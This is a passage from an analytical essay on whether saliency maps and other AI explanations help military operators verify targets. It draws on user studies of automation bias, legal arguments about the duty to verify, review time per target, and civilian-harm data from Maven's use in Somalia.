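Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) reached the more hopeful conclusion that explanations can reduce overreliance when they make the machine's answer easy to check. An operator who would need to watch ten minutes of video to test a label may accept it without checking. If an explanation pointed to a feature that could confirm or rule out the label in five seconds, the same operator might well look.

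In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, training pictures sometimes helped users see the model's mistakes. In one case, the model had labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, and the three training pictures showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird lacked. A heat map would often mark the main object whether the label was right or wrong.

The same kind of help was less reliable with dog breeds. On ordinary pictures, weighted by how often they occur, people who saw training pictures were right 82.9% of the time, compared with 81.1% for an automatic rule that accepted labels with a high enough score. But on the adversarial pictures, the training pictures often showed a breed that looked almost identical to the true one, and non-experts could not see the difference.

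Pictures of known launchers might help an operator notice that the truck has no turntable. But if the thermal image shows only tubes from above, the launchers and the pipe carrier may look alike.

A highlight on the tubes makes it easy to check whether there are tubes, but the operator needs to know what the tubes are for. Checking the easier point may leave the operator feeling that they have given the harder one enough attention. In a 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues also cite, Romeo and Conti favour designs that make people engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. They write that simplistic explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI, and that explanations that demand too much mental effort can also increase it.

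### What ratings of trust measure

A map can also seem trustworthy without helping anyone find a mistake. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) showed derivative maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The maps came from three versions of each model. The first had ordinary training. The second had adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small, deliberate changes to an image. The third had adversarial training plus a step that smooths the patterns inside the network.

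The students rated 60 pairs of images and maps from 1 to 5 on whether the map gave enough information to understand the model's decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

| Training | Sufficiency | Trust | Accuracy on clothing pictures | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.3% | 80.8% |

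The students gave the highest ratings to maps from models that were about ten percentage points less accurate than the ordinary ones. Those models may have been preferable for some purposes, since they were right much more often on deliberately altered images, but the students could not have learned that from the maps. Some students praised the smoothed maps for matching the object better, which is a judgement of plausibility.

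Bhusal and colleagues did not ask the students to pick out wrong predictions, so the ratings don't show whether the smoother maps would have helped them do so. The ratings also don't show that the maps misrepresented the models. The smoothed models' derivative maps scored slightly better than those of the ordinary models on ROAD, one test of faithfulness, though ROAD may favour blurred maps.

People may also be willing to give up accuracy for an explanation. Kim and colleagues asked participants how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it to one with them. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. The questions were hypothetical, and explanations could have other benefits. Still, a buyer who accepted that loss of accuracy might get a system that raises more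 false alarms, with maps that reassure operators the detections are correct.

### Experiments close to the military task

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an imaginary military task. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, they gave an answer in each of ten further rounds. In most of those ten, they then received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer.

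The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still undergoing testing. They chose at random whether the advice was correct, so the advisers described as extensively tested were no more reliable than the others. Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most.

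People who did better in practice were less easily swayed by AI advice. Those who got all five practice rounds right changed their answer 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got all five wrong. But participants averaged only 2.65 correct rounds, little better than tossing a coin, and someone who is guessing can sensibly follow advice that might be more accurate.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer after an estimated 8.3% of the AI's wrong recommendations, compared with 18.2% for the survey group. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often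 when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Such descriptions carried no information about accuracy in this experiment, although it would be wise to consider them if they were reliable.

Horowitz and Kahn write that failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people in 2003. Kahn and colleagues give the opposite example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

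The aircraft experiments did not use saliency maps, and they measured only whether advice made people change an answer. They therefore could not detect double counting, in which advice that agrees with a person's answer makes them too sure of it. If a participant wrongly took an aircraft for an enemy and the algorithm agreed, the experiments recorded no change, however much the agreement raised the participant's confidence. The operator with the pipe carrier has likewise made a wrong identification that the algorithm supports.

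*AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024) describes naval tests in which operators classified sonar images in a search for underwater mines. The assistance ranged from none to recognition software with heat maps. The heat maps did not improve the classifications and made the operators slower, but half of the operators still saw some use in them. A related paper, *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, lists the measures as the probability of correct classification, the probability of a false alarm and the time taken.

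The sonar result is the best available evidence on whether saliency maps help military operators recognise objects, and it is discouraging. It does not show that the maps made operators accept more false alarms. None of these experiments gave saliency maps to trained operators who were deciding whether to attack.

Such operators would probably also find wrong labels hard to spot, because a faithful map of a pipe carrier lacks the information they would need. The acceptance rates are less likely to apply to them. An operator who knows that people may die could check more carefully than someone paid to classify pictures of birds, but one who expects an imminent rocket attack could accept the label more readily.

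### Time pressure, training and the order of display

Horowitz and Kahn varied the time limit together with other sources of difficulty. In the easier rounds, participants had ten seconds and could see at least part of every identifying feature. In the harder rounds, they had seven seconds and a feature could be completely hidden. The harder rounds raised the rate of changed answers by about 3.5 percentage points with AI advice and 4.1 with human advice. People seem to have relied more on either adviser when the task was harder, but the experiment cannot show how much of this was due to the shorter time limit.

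A saliency map may make time pressure worse, since the sonar operators took longer with one. If an operator has 20 seconds and spends five on the overlay, 15 remain for the image, the surroundings and the radio. The operator gains little from those five seconds if the highlight only marks tubes they have already noticed.

Training could explain why the cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public. All cadets study military technology and decision-making, and West Point also teaches them about AI. But Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove this. The cadets were better at the task, with 77% of practice answers correct compared with 52% for the public. The two groups also took part three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. After the researchers adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, trust in AI, age and sex, the cadets still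 made fewer errors. None of those factors made a significant difference, so it isn't clear which part of a cadet's training another force should copy.

Knowing how saliency maps work may not make them useful for spotting errors. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their test of everyday objects with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68% of the time, and the six who saw training pictures were right 77% of the time. The Grad-CAM experts did no better than the lay users, who had averaged 73%, though with only five experts this may be due to chance.

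The order in which an operator sees the image, the label and the map determines which judgements can be independent. In the earlier calculation, an analyst's agreement raised the probability of a launcher to 89% if the analyst judged the image before the label appeared, but only to 75% if they judged it afterwards.

The experimental evidence on whether it matters if operators decide before or after seeing advice is indirect. Participants in the aircraft experiments answered before receiving advice, while those in the studies by Nguyen and Kim saw the model's prediction, or a map of it, before they decided. The aircraft experiments found much lower rates of wrong acceptance, but the tasks and measures differ too much to attribute this to the order. A fair test would show the same images to comparable groups of operators and vary whether they answer before or after seeing the advice.

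Some evidence suggests that labels affect how people read saliency maps. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which people looking for faults in models relied heavily on the predicted labels rather than on the maps. Kim and colleagues found that telling participants what a picture really showed made them slightly worse at choosing the correct prediction from its maps. They suggest that the name led people to favour maps that fell neatly on the named object, even though this was a poor guide. An operator who reads "rocket launcher" before seeing the highlight may favour a map that highlights the tubes for the same reason.

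Asking for the operator's judgement first has a drawback, because people may cling to an answer once they have given it. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and members of the public each failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of the easier rounds with AI advice. Judging by the number of rounds, however, this figure appears to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice and who had nothing to change, which would overstate how often people rejected good advice.

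Recording the operator's first judgement also helps the commander. If the operator wrote "truck with tubes, type unclear" before the label appeared and "launcher confirmed" after seeing the highlight, the commander can ask what changed. An operator who can point only to the highlighted tubes has given the commander reason not to count the confirmation as a second source.

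## Whether looking at a map counts as verification

An operator who studies a saliency map before reporting a launcher may believe that doing so satisfies the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about how far that duty depends on understanding a model's output. Most of them write about explanation in general, but a saliency map explains unusually little, because it shows which parts of an image influenced the model but not why.

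### Knowing the basis of a recommendation

Scott Sullivan, a professor at West Point, makes the case for explanation in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). His argument about verification has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A commander must verify that a target is a military objective.
2. Verifying a recommended target requires knowing what information led to the recommendation and how the system weighed it.
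3. Opaque models hide this from the commander.
4. So a commander who relies on an opaque model will struggle to meet the duty, and explanation matters to lawful use.

Sullivan gives three reasons why military models are opaque. Armed forces keep the details secret, most people lack the technical knowledge to follow them, and neural networks process information so differently from people that even an expert with full access could not turn the calculations into reasons a person could understand.

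The second premise is too strong. Someone who receives an anonymous tip about a fire can verify it by going to look, without learning who sent the tip or why. Similarly, a commander who sends a second drone and sees soldiers loading rockets into the tubes has verified the target, regardless of how the model reached its label. The premise is more convincing when the label is the main evidence, as may often happen if a system recommends hundreds of targets.

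Even then, a saliency map gives a commander only part of what Sullivan asks for. A map of the truck shows that the tubes counted for more than the road. It doesn't show what the model identified the tubes as, or that the model has no label for pipe carriers. In November 2023, the United States and several other countries adopted a political declaration on military AI that calls for transparent and auditable data sources and design procedures. Sullivan regrets that the declaration doesn't mention explainability, but for this truck, auditable design documents would reveal the missing label.

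Sullivan also wants commanders to understand how a system has weighed civilian harm against military advantage. A saliency map cannot help with that, because the model that labelled the truck weighed neither.

### When opacity could breach the law

*Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) reaches a stronger legal conclusion about a narrower class of systems. It mainly covers weapons that act in the physical world and leaves aside decision-support software, so its argument applies to the operator's display only by analogy.

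Kwik and Van Engers find no rule that prohibits opaque AI as such. But several legal duties depend on people being able to foresee what a weapon will do. A state has to establish that the weapon can distinguish military from civilian targets, a commander has to estimate its effects before using it, and investigators have to find the cause when something goes wrong. A fully opaque weapon would make these duties difficult or impossible to fulfil, so a state that used one could breach the law. Opacity comes in degrees, though, and they do not say how much the law allows.

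They want developers to make systems interpretable during design and testing, but write that at the moment of use "it would probably not be reasonable or efficient to push for interpretation". A commander then needs to know how the system is likely to perform in the situation at hand. Developers can tell commanders about the weaknesses they have found, and legal reviewers can approve a system subject to restrictions. For example, if developers looked at hundreds of maps and found that the model relied on gravel, the force could forbid operators to rely on the label "rocket launcher" on gravel roads, a rule operators could follow without seeing a map.

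Kwik and Van Engers use the Patriot accidents of 2003, in which the missiles hit friendly aircraft, to show the danger of omitting this step. According to studies they cite, a main cause was that the designers had paid too little attention to finding the system's weaknesses. The operators therefore did not know about these weaknesses and could not act to prevent the accidents.

Interpretability may require more development time and money, and may reduce accuracy. Giving up accuracy is hard to justify if a more accurate system would kill fewer civilians. Kwik and Van Engers do not settle the right balance between performance and interpretability, but they rule out pursuing performance at the expense of all interpretability. Sullivan doubts that the two always conflict, since opaque models do not necessarily perform better.

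Software can compute a saliency map for a finished model without changing it, so the map seems to avoid the trade-off with accuracy. This is probably part of its appeal to a buyer. But the ratings collected by Bhusal and colleagues suggest that a force could still lose accuracy if it chose its model for the quality of its maps.

### Why users may need something else

In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), Nathan Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, accepts that explanations are valuable but thinks they are being offered to the wrong people. He argues that they mostly help designers and troubleshooters, who have time to study a fault and can correct it. The Swedish defence research agency has reached a similar view about developers. People using a system in combat need to predict when it will work and when it will fail, and Wood thinks they learn this by training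 with that system over a long period.

Wood compares operators to dog handlers. He can tell apart six ways his own dog sniffs, including one for when it knows food is nearby and another for when it has found something disgusting to roll in. He could describe the differences to a stranger, but a stranger told to watch for "faster" sniffing would not know how fast the dog usually sniffs. An explanation of one decision by a recognition model has the same weakness if the operator doesn't know how the model usually behaves.

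Wood also thinks explanations can do harm. A short one may omit the factor that caused a mistake, and a full one may take too long to read under fire. Commanders may reduce training because they assume that anyone who can read explanations can operate any system that provides them. They may also treat explainability as a "check box" that makes a system permissible to use. Wood's example of a misleading explanation is Rudin's pair of nearly identical heat maps for a husky and a flute, so his argument applies directly to saliency maps. However, he gives no experimental evidence of how soldiers respond to them.

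The comparison with dogs has a limit that Wood doesn't discuss. A dog's owner soon finds out whether there was food, but an operator may never find out what was in a truck, especially after a missile has destroyed it. The operator will learn little about the model's mistakes from a hundred labels that nobody checked. Without this feedback, familiarity with the model could make operators more confident without making them better at recognizing its mistakes.

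Feedback on the model's past labels can greatly improve an operator's estimate of whether the next label is correct. Suppose the model labelled 30 trucks on one road "rocket launcher", and ground patrols inspected them and found that only 10 were launchers. An operator who knew this would put the probability that the next labelled truck on that road is a launcher closer to 33% than to 67%. A saliency map of the truck would not provide this correction.

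Wood treats the USS Vincennes's attack on the Iranian airliner as a failure of teamwork between people and machines. He quotes an account that blames a poor interface and overconfidence in the ship's combat system, whereas Kahn and colleagues blame the crew for overruling the system. The accounts disagree about whether the crew trusted the machine too much or too little, but it isn't clear in either that an explanation of the system's reasoning would have fixed the problem.

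Sullivan and Wood disagree most sharply about whether a record of good performance is enough. A record gives an average, and this truck may differ from the tested vehicles in some way that matters. Sullivan is right that a reason would be valuable in such a case. But a saliency map doesn't give a reason, so an operator could accept his argument and still have no use for a highlight on the tubes.

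### The map as confirmation

A supporter of saliency maps could point out that the law requires everything feasible to verify a target. Looking at a map takes a few seconds, so on this view an operator who has one should look at it.

That may be true, but looking at the map still does not verify the target. A map that highlights the object barely changes the probability that the object is a launcher, so the duty to look for better information remains.

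Using a map this way could even weaken compliance with the law. If the procedure has a line for "explanation reviewed", a literal version of Wood's check box, an operator can complete it whenever the map highlights a pipe carrier's pipes. The file would then record a precaution that had almost no chance of preventing the mistake.

### The map as a reason for doubt

The case for including off-object maps in the procedure is stronger, because an off-object map is stronger evidence against a label than an on-object map is for it. If the map was off-object, the operator would have to obtain further evidence before reporting a launcher, but would not reject the label.

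Before adopting such a rule, a force would need to know that the mapping method is faithful for this model and this kind of imagery. It would also need to know how often correct and false alarms have off-object maps. Measuring the second rate takes more work than it may seem. If $b$ is the share of false alarms with off-object maps and $m$ the acceptable margin of error, the number of false alarms needed for a conventional 95% confidence interval is about

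$$n\approx\frac{1.96^2\,b(1-b)}{m^2}$$

For a share of 10% and a margin of three percentage points, this comes to 384 false alarms. If one label in three is false, the force would have to establish the true identity of about 1,150 labelled trucks. It would have to repeat much of this work after moving to a new region or updating the model.

Unfaithful maps will also raise false doubts. The table uses the same 270 labelled trucks, 90 of which are not launchers. It compares two sets of maps. The first has the rates used before, and the second comes from a method that also misplaces one in ten of the highlights that would have fallen on the truck.

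| | Trucks flagged for a further check | Launchers among them | False alarms among them | False alarms expected in a random sample of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rates | 18 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| One in ten highlights misplaced | 43 | 26 | 17 | 14 |

With the misplaced highlights, the rule finds only about three more false alarms than checking 43 trucks at random would. It also delays 26 attacks on real launchers instead of 9. The delay may do little harm if a drone is overhead and the launcher is parked, but it could get people killed if the launcher is about to fire, and the commander may then reasonably decide to skip the check.

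The objection therefore adds a condition to the rule but doesn't defeat it. Wrongly doubting a target leads to another look, while wrongly confirming one may lead to an attack on a civilian. If tests show that flagged trucks are hardly more likely than others to be false alarms, the force should drop the rule and choose which trucks to check in some other way.

The software could compute maps in the background and alert the operator only to off-object ones, so that nobody sees a reassuring picture of highlighted tubes. But operators might also find the absence of an alert reassuring and treat the truck as a verified target. At the original rates, 81 of the 90 false alarms have on-object maps and would trigger no alert. Every truck without an alert would therefore still need the same verification as it would without the software.

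### The map as a record

Investigators can use a saliency map in ways that an operator can't, because they have time, can compare many cases, and often already know that the label was false. If the map highlighted the tubes of a destroyed pipe carrier, that would help them understand why the model mislabeled it.

States also have a legal duty to prevent violations from recurring. Kwik and Van Engers argue that this requires them to find out why a system failed and to correct any other systems that use the same algorithm. Finding the cause is especially hard when the weapon carrying the software destroys itself on impact.

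A saved map is of limited importance to this work because a technician can recompute it if the force keeps the image, the exact version of the model and the settings of the mapping method. The technician can also compute maps for other labels and run tests with parts of the image covered. But nobody can later reconstruct from the model what the operator saw and thought, so the useful record is the display as it appeared, with the time, the operator's judgements before and after seeing the label, and any further checks.

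Such a record could help the operator by showing that they followed the procedure, or harm them by showing that the map highlighted the road and they attacked without asking why.

### Whether a mistake based on a map was reasonable

Suppose the operator reports a launcher, the commander approves the strike, and the missile kills the driver of a pipe carrier. The display showed the label, a score of 0.92 and a clear highlight on the tubes. Neither the operator nor the commander sought other evidence.

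In their defence, the law judges decisions by the information available at the time. Kwik and Van Engers write that it doesn't penalise people who acted rationally and in good faith on reasonable expectations that proved mistaken. The force had approved the display and perhaps trained operators to use the map as a check. Soldiers have to trust a lot of equipment they cannot test themselves, and here the map was faithful and the tubes were real, so there was no malfunction for them to notice.

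On the other hand, the operator could see that the map highlighted tubes, and did not need to understand neural networks to ask what else carries tubes. If a second drone was ten minutes away and nobody was in immediate danger, the failure to wait is hard to excuse, whatever the map showed.

The published research on the flaws of saliency maps matters more for judging the force than for judging the operator. A junior soldier has no duty to read machine learning papers, but the office that bought the display and the lawyers who reviewed it had the time and responsibility to find out what its maps could show. By Kwik and Van Engers' reasoning, people can more easily be blamed if they knew or should have known about a weakness. Tests of randomised networks had appeared in 2018, and by 2024 a naval trial with sonar images had found that heat maps did not improve operators' classifications.

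None of these studies tested the force's model on thermal images of trucks, so the flaws they found don't prove that this map was unfaithful. For the same reason, the force had no published evidence that its maps worked, and it could have run its own tests before telling operators to rely on them.

Operators can follow a procedure and still misidentify a target. On 1 April 2018, American drones attacked a pickup truck in Somalia and killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, who was 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam. A Pentagon inquiry, described in The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023), found that the task force had followed standard operating procedures but had mistaken the woman and child for one adult man. The published account of the inquiry does not mention AI. If a procedure permits an attack on too little evidence, following it may excuse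 the operator, but this raises the question of whether commanders should have adopted the procedure.

The same distinction applies to the map. An operator trained by the force to treat a highlight as confirmation might have a reasonable excuse for relying on it, though a weak one if better evidence was available. The people who taught this without testing it would have a much weaker excuse. An operator who had learned that a highlight on the tubes confirms nothing would not have that excuse.

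Criminal liability is a separate, narrower issue. The International Criminal Court generally requires that a person knew the unlawful result would occur in the ordinary course of events. An operator who sincerely mistook the truck for a launcher would not have had that knowledge. Kwik and Van Engers worry that opacity can protect designers and users by keeping them ignorant, but the state may still be responsible for failing to take feasible precautions.

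### How much checking the pace allows

What is feasible depends partly on how many targets people have to check. If $n$ reviewers each work $h$ hours on $N$ targets, the average time for each target is

$$t=\frac{nh}{N}$$

Israeli officials credited one AI system with raising the number of potential targets found in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day, according to reports that Sullivan cites. Ten analysts who each work eight hours a day, 220 days a year, would have 352 hours of analyst time per target at 50 targets a year, but only 48 minutes at 100 a day. That is enough time to look at a map that appears in a tenth of a second, but not to observe a target for a day.

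American officials say that people remain in charge. Lyngaas reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." The law holds commanders responsible for their decisions, Lyngaas notes, but sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process they may use AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The witnesses were critics, and their testimony did not measure how long reviewers spend on a target.

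Some officials agree that the rules are out of date, but not on how to fix them. In May, Senator Joni Ernst said that the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace its directive on autonomous weapons was not designed for. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He cited what adversaries can now do and lessons from the war with Iran, so he may not have meant that approval should be slower.

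A commander may argue that the circumstances allowed only 48 minutes, or two minutes. This is persuasive when rockets are already landing on friendly troops, but less so when the attacker has chosen to strike a thousand places in a day and could have chosen fewer. If that choice counted as a limit on what is feasible, a force could reduce its duty to verify by buying software that finds more targets.

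### Maven in Somalia

Supporters of AI in targeting expect it to make attacks more accurate, which would be a good reason to accept less time for human checks. In *Maven's dawn*, a study for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, Shabibi (2026) looked for evidence of greater accuracy in Somalia. Maven's image-recognition software arrived there in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes from the two years before that date and the two years after.

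The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), which summarizes the version The Intercept published. The last row is calculated from these figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
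| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose by roughly six percentage points, but this could be due to chance, since the margin of error is about eleven points if the strikes are treated as independent.

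The larger problem is that other things changed at nearly the same time. In 2017, the Trump administration designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" and dropped the requirement of near certainty for strikes there. According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, commanders could now attack anyone they judged to be a member of the militant group al-Shabaab, whereas previously the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. Fewer agencies had to vet each attack, officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes and deaths without Maven. The new rules were also in force during the last months of the "before" period, so their own effect is hard to isolate too.

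No one outside the government knows which strikes used Maven, because that information is classified. Shabibi, in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), claims only that there is no evidence that the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that claim, but they don't show that Maven caused the rise in civilian deaths, or rule out that strikes using it were more accurate than other strikes under the same rules. Comparing those two groups would be much more informative, but only the Pentagon has the records to do it.

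Bot Mutiny's summary of the article includes no reply from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson said that Maven's technology was critical to deterring wars and protecting civilians in them, but did not address the figures.

Shabibi also describes a case in Syria where the software apparently worked as intended. During the 2019 raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. A saliency map of that detection might have marked the vehicle perfectly, but the commander would have learned nothing from it about the men inside.
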